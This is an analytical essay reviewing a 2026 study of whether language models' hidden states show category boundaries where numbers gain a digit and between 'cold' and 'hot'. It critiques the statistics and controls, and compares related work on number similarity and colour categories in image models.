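*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether language models have a category boundary where numbers gain a digit. The six models had 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Five were chat models, and the sixth was the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Cacioli put each number from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged the hidden states over four sentences, and computed the cosine distance between every pair of numbers.

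The study compares two formulas for these distances. The continuous formula uses only the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers. The second formula adds 1 when the numbers lie on opposite sides of 10. A companion study, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), supports the use of logarithms, reporting that logarithmic distances fitted better than linear ones at every layer tested.

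Take 9 and 10, and then 18 and 20. The ratio is the same in both pairs, so the continuous formula gives the same distance:

- ln(10/9) = 0.105
- ln(20/18) = 0.105

Adding the boundary term increases the distance between 9 and 10 to 1.105, while 18 and 20 stay 0.105 apart. This makes 9 and 10 further apart than 4 and 9, whose distance is ln(9/4) = 0.811.

Cacioli scored each formula by the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured distances for the 136 pairs. The table gives the average gain in this correlation from adding the boundary term, over a group of middle layers. The series around 100 ran from 70 to 130, and a control series ran from 130 to 170 with a fictitious boundary at 150. The last column comes from a separate regression for the boundary at 10. It shows how much more of the variation in distance a boundary term explains after accounting for logarithmic distance.

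| Model | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | Gain at 150 (control) | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 | 17% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 | 27% |

The boundary term improved the fit at 10 and 100 in every middle layer of every model. In another control, which used the numbers 11 to 19 and a made-up boundary at 15, the term made the fit worse in all six models.

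The gains at 10 are small because the continuous formula already fits well. In the chat version of Llama, the formula's best correlation was 0.921 without the boundary term and 0.940 with it. The hidden states mostly follow a smooth scale, with an added jump at the boundary.

The distances between neighbours show the jump more directly. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average of the other steps, while the step at 15 was about average. Logarithmic spacing can't explain this, because it would make the step from 9 to 10 only about 5% longer than the average of the other steps from 4 to 20.

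Cacioli attributes the larger gains at 100 to a bigger change in the written form, but numbers gain one digit at both 10 and 100. The two series also differ in range. The largest number is less than twice the smallest in the series from 70 to 130, but five times the smallest in the series from 4 to 20. Relative to the range of logarithmic distances, a jump of the same size would therefore be about 2.6 times as large at 100, and would stand out more even if the models treated the two boundaries alike.

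The statistics make the result look somewhat more certain than it is. The 136 distances come from only 17 numbers, so an unusual hidden state for the number 10 would affect 16 of the distances. Neighbouring layers are not independent either, because each takes the previous layer's output as its input. A boundary term can also capture anything the smooth formula misses. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) gives the same warning about a similar comparison, in which a term for the ends of sentences improved predictions of reading times and hidden states.

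### What changes between 9 and 10

For four of the models, the number of tokens changes with the number of digits. Gemma and Qwen, for example, encode "9" as one token and "10" as two. But Llama encodes 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each, and its hidden states still jump at both boundaries. Cacioli concludes that an extra character is enough to produce the effect and that an extra token only strengthens it.

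However, Llama receives "10" as a single token rather than as two characters. If the written form affects Llama, the model must have learned about it from how people use these numbers in text. One-digit and two-digit numbers appear in different contexts, so Llama could have learned to separate them without any abrupt change in its input.

A model's hidden states may also reflect how similar two numbers look, with no special role for the number of digits. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of numbers from 0 to 999, each of which was a single token. Logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings on average. Adding edit distance, the number of character changes, additions or deletions needed to turn one number into the other, raised this to 73%. They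 found traces of both distances in the hidden states of a later Llama model.

At 10, edit distance and Cacioli's boundary term are almost the same. Of the 66 pairs that straddle the boundary, 60 have an edit distance of 2 (the exceptions are pairs such as 4 and 14). Of the 70 pairs on the same side, 61 have an edit distance of 1. The control at 15 can't separate the two explanations, because going from 14 to 15 changes only one character. A series from 21 to 39 could, because going from 29 to 30 changes two characters but adds no digit. If the distances jumped there too, the models would be responding mainly to the characters that differ rather than to the number of digits. Levy and Geva (2024) found in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent each digit of a number separately, which gives some reason to expect this result.

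Either explanation matters for studies of "tall". Going from 181 to 182 cm changes one digit, but going from 179 to 180 cm, in the middle of the borderline region, changes two. A researcher who found a long step at 180 cm might mistake it for the boundary of "tall". She can check by putting the same numbers into sentences about something else, such as "The rope is 180 cm long." If the step is just as long in those sentences, it comes from the numbers.

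### Hot and cold

Cacioli also looked for a boundary that people draw with words, between cold and hot. The temperatures ran from −20 to 100°C, and the boundary was set at about 22°C, where nothing notable changes in how the numbers are written. Adding a boundary term made the fit worse in all six models, by 0.009 to 0.069. So the distances jump where the written form changes, but show no comparable jump between "cold" and "hot". A vague concept is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a clear boundary in the hidden states.

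But the test was poorly suited to finding a vague boundary. The formula adds the full 1 to the distance between 21 and 23°C, as if the whole change from cold to hot happened between them. If a model represented "hot" by degrees, that pair would be only slightly further apart than usual, and most of the extra distance would build up over a wider range. The boundary also depends on the comparison class, since 22°C is cold for a bath and comfortable for a living room.

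Fixing the term at 1 makes even a sharp boundary easy to miss. Suppose the numbers from 4 to 20 had a boundary at 10 that added 0.1 to every distance across it. The distance between 9 and 10 would nearly double, from 0.105 to 0.205, but the continuous formula would still rank the pairs better, because the formula with the fixed term would wrongly put 9 and 10 further apart than 4 and 9. A regression that estimates the size of the jump, like the one Cacioli used for numbers, would be a fairer test of temperature.

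The way the numbers are written also changes along the temperature series. The minus sign disappears at 0 and a second digit appears at 10, both on the cold side. If these changes stretch distances as they do for plain numbers, they increase the distances between cold temperatures and make a boundary at 22°C fit worse. Converting the series to Fahrenheit would move these changes to other temperatures without moving the boundary between cold and hot, provided the model uses the unit, which the model in the earlier temperature study largely did not do.

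A temperature control with a fictitious boundary at 43°C provides weak evidence of a small effect. The boundary term lowered the correlation by 0.054 to 0.065 in the control. It lowered the correlation less at the real boundary in four of the six models, and in Qwen the loss was only 0.009, compared with 0.063 in the control. The two series cover different ranges, which limits the comparison, but the difference is a reason not to conclude that the real boundary has no effect. Cacioli acknowledges that "hot" and "cold" are fuzzy and suggests trying sharper categories, such as singular and plural. That would test whether meaning can ever produce a jump, though it would tell us little about vague concepts.

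### Answers, made-up words and interventions

A jump in the distances also doesn't mean that a model can name the categories on either side. Cacioli asked the five chat models whether each number had one digit or two. Gemma's answers switched at exactly 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12. The answers from Llama, Mistral and Phi never switched reliably, although the distances between their hidden states also jumped at 10.

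Cacioli takes this as evidence that the hidden states contain a category the model cannot report. But the failures may have more to do with the questions, which offered two options labelled A and B. A model that can't handle this format may still be able to report how many digits 9 has. Mistral mostly chose by the order of the options, and only Qwen's answers switched at about the same number under all three wordings Cacioli tried.

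The models' confidence is some evidence that the boundary affects their answers. When Cacioli asked which of two numbers was larger, five of the six models favoured one option more strongly for pairs on opposite sides of 10 than for pairs on the same side with a similar ratio. But the difference was not significant for the closest pairs, such as 9 and 10, where categorical perception should matter most.

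In another control, 17 made-up words such as "glorp" and "tazmo" replaced the numbers. When the prompt gave no order for the words, a fictitious boundary had almost no effect. When the prompt listed them in order, the boundary term raised the correlation by 0.004 to 0.017. Cacioli sees this as a weak version of the effect at 10. But nothing in the list divided the words into two groups, so the method may produce gains of this size even without a boundary. The chat version of Llama gained only 0.023 at 10, not far above this range.

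The sizes are also hard to compare because distances between words were measured by their positions in the list instead of by logarithms. Neighbouring words are 1 apart, so a boundary term that stayed at 1 would only double the distance between the two words at the boundary. The same term makes the distance between 9 and 10 more than ten times as large, because their logarithms are much less than 1 apart.

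Cacioli moved the hidden states of the chat version of Llama along a direction that separated numbers below 10 from the rest. At layer 5, the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger changed by 0.621, about 70 times as much as with random directions. At layer 16, where the jump in the distances is much clearer, it changed by only 0.018. The model may therefore not use the boundary in the layers where it is clearest.

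This conclusion needs more support. Numbers below 10 are also smaller, so the direction probably encodes size as well as the number of digits, and the question was about size. The classifier's perfect accuracy doesn't reduce this concern, because it had only 17 hidden states to separate. If hidden states grow from layer to layer, as they often do, a push of a given length also has less effect in later layers.

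Cacioli registered the hypotheses in advance and reported the ones that failed, which makes the main result more credible. The paper is still a single-author preprint on fairly small models, and nobody appears to have published a replication. The long step from 9 to 10 is the safest finding because it doesn't depend on the size of the boundary term.

### Series of colours

Colours are a better test of vague boundaries, since hue changes continuously and a picture contains no digits. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 100 evenly spaced hues from the colour wheel used in image software, in each of three models that process images and text. The vectors formed a loop, and those for greens lay unusually close together in all three models.

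That resembles categorical perception, but Savietto and colleagues don't claim to have shown it, and they leave open whether the pattern comes from the models' vocabulary. The spacing of the hues may also contribute. Equal steps on this colour wheel don't look equal to people, and many of its greens look alike, so a model could place them close together without having a category "green".

In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) dealt with this problem by removing the effect of perceived colour difference. For 330 standard colours, they measured how much correlation then remained between distances inside 11 image models and distances based on graded membership in 86 colour categories, such as how far a colour counts as dark red. The membership degrees came from a survey of 2,496 people. Igali and Shamoi estimated the uncertainty of the remaining correlation by resampling colours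 instead of pairs, which avoids treating pairs that share a colour as independent.

The remaining correlation was about 0.46 for two models trained to fill in missing parts of images, and at most 0.28 for the other nine. When Igali and Shamoi instead assigned each colour to its main category, the models looked much the same, so a test with crisp categories would not have shown the largest difference between them.

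It is less certain that the two models match human categories in particular. The membership degrees are a function of hue, saturation and intensity, which can be calculated directly from a pixel's red, green and blue values. A model that fills in missing pixels has to store those values accurately, so some of the remaining correlation could reflect them. Also removing the effect of distance in red, green and blue would show how much.

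A trained classifier can be useful here if the researcher varies its training examples. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) trained new output layers on narrow bands of hue and recorded where the classification of the hues in between switched from one band to the next. They then shifted all the bands along the colour wheel and repeated this. The switch points mostly stayed where they were, whereas they should have moved with the bands if the network stored hue evenly. They also largely agreed with the boundaries of ten people who did a similar task. The boundaries were much less like human ones in a network trained to tell natural scenes from artificial ones, so the task a network learns affects where its boundaries lie.

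For "tall", a researcher could train a probe on men of 160 to 165 cm and men of 190 to 195 cm, then shift both groups up by 5 cm and train it again. If the network stores only height, the threshold should rise by about 5 cm. A threshold that stayed at 180 cm would suggest that something in the hidden states changes there. The sentences about rope would show whether that change was due only to the digits.
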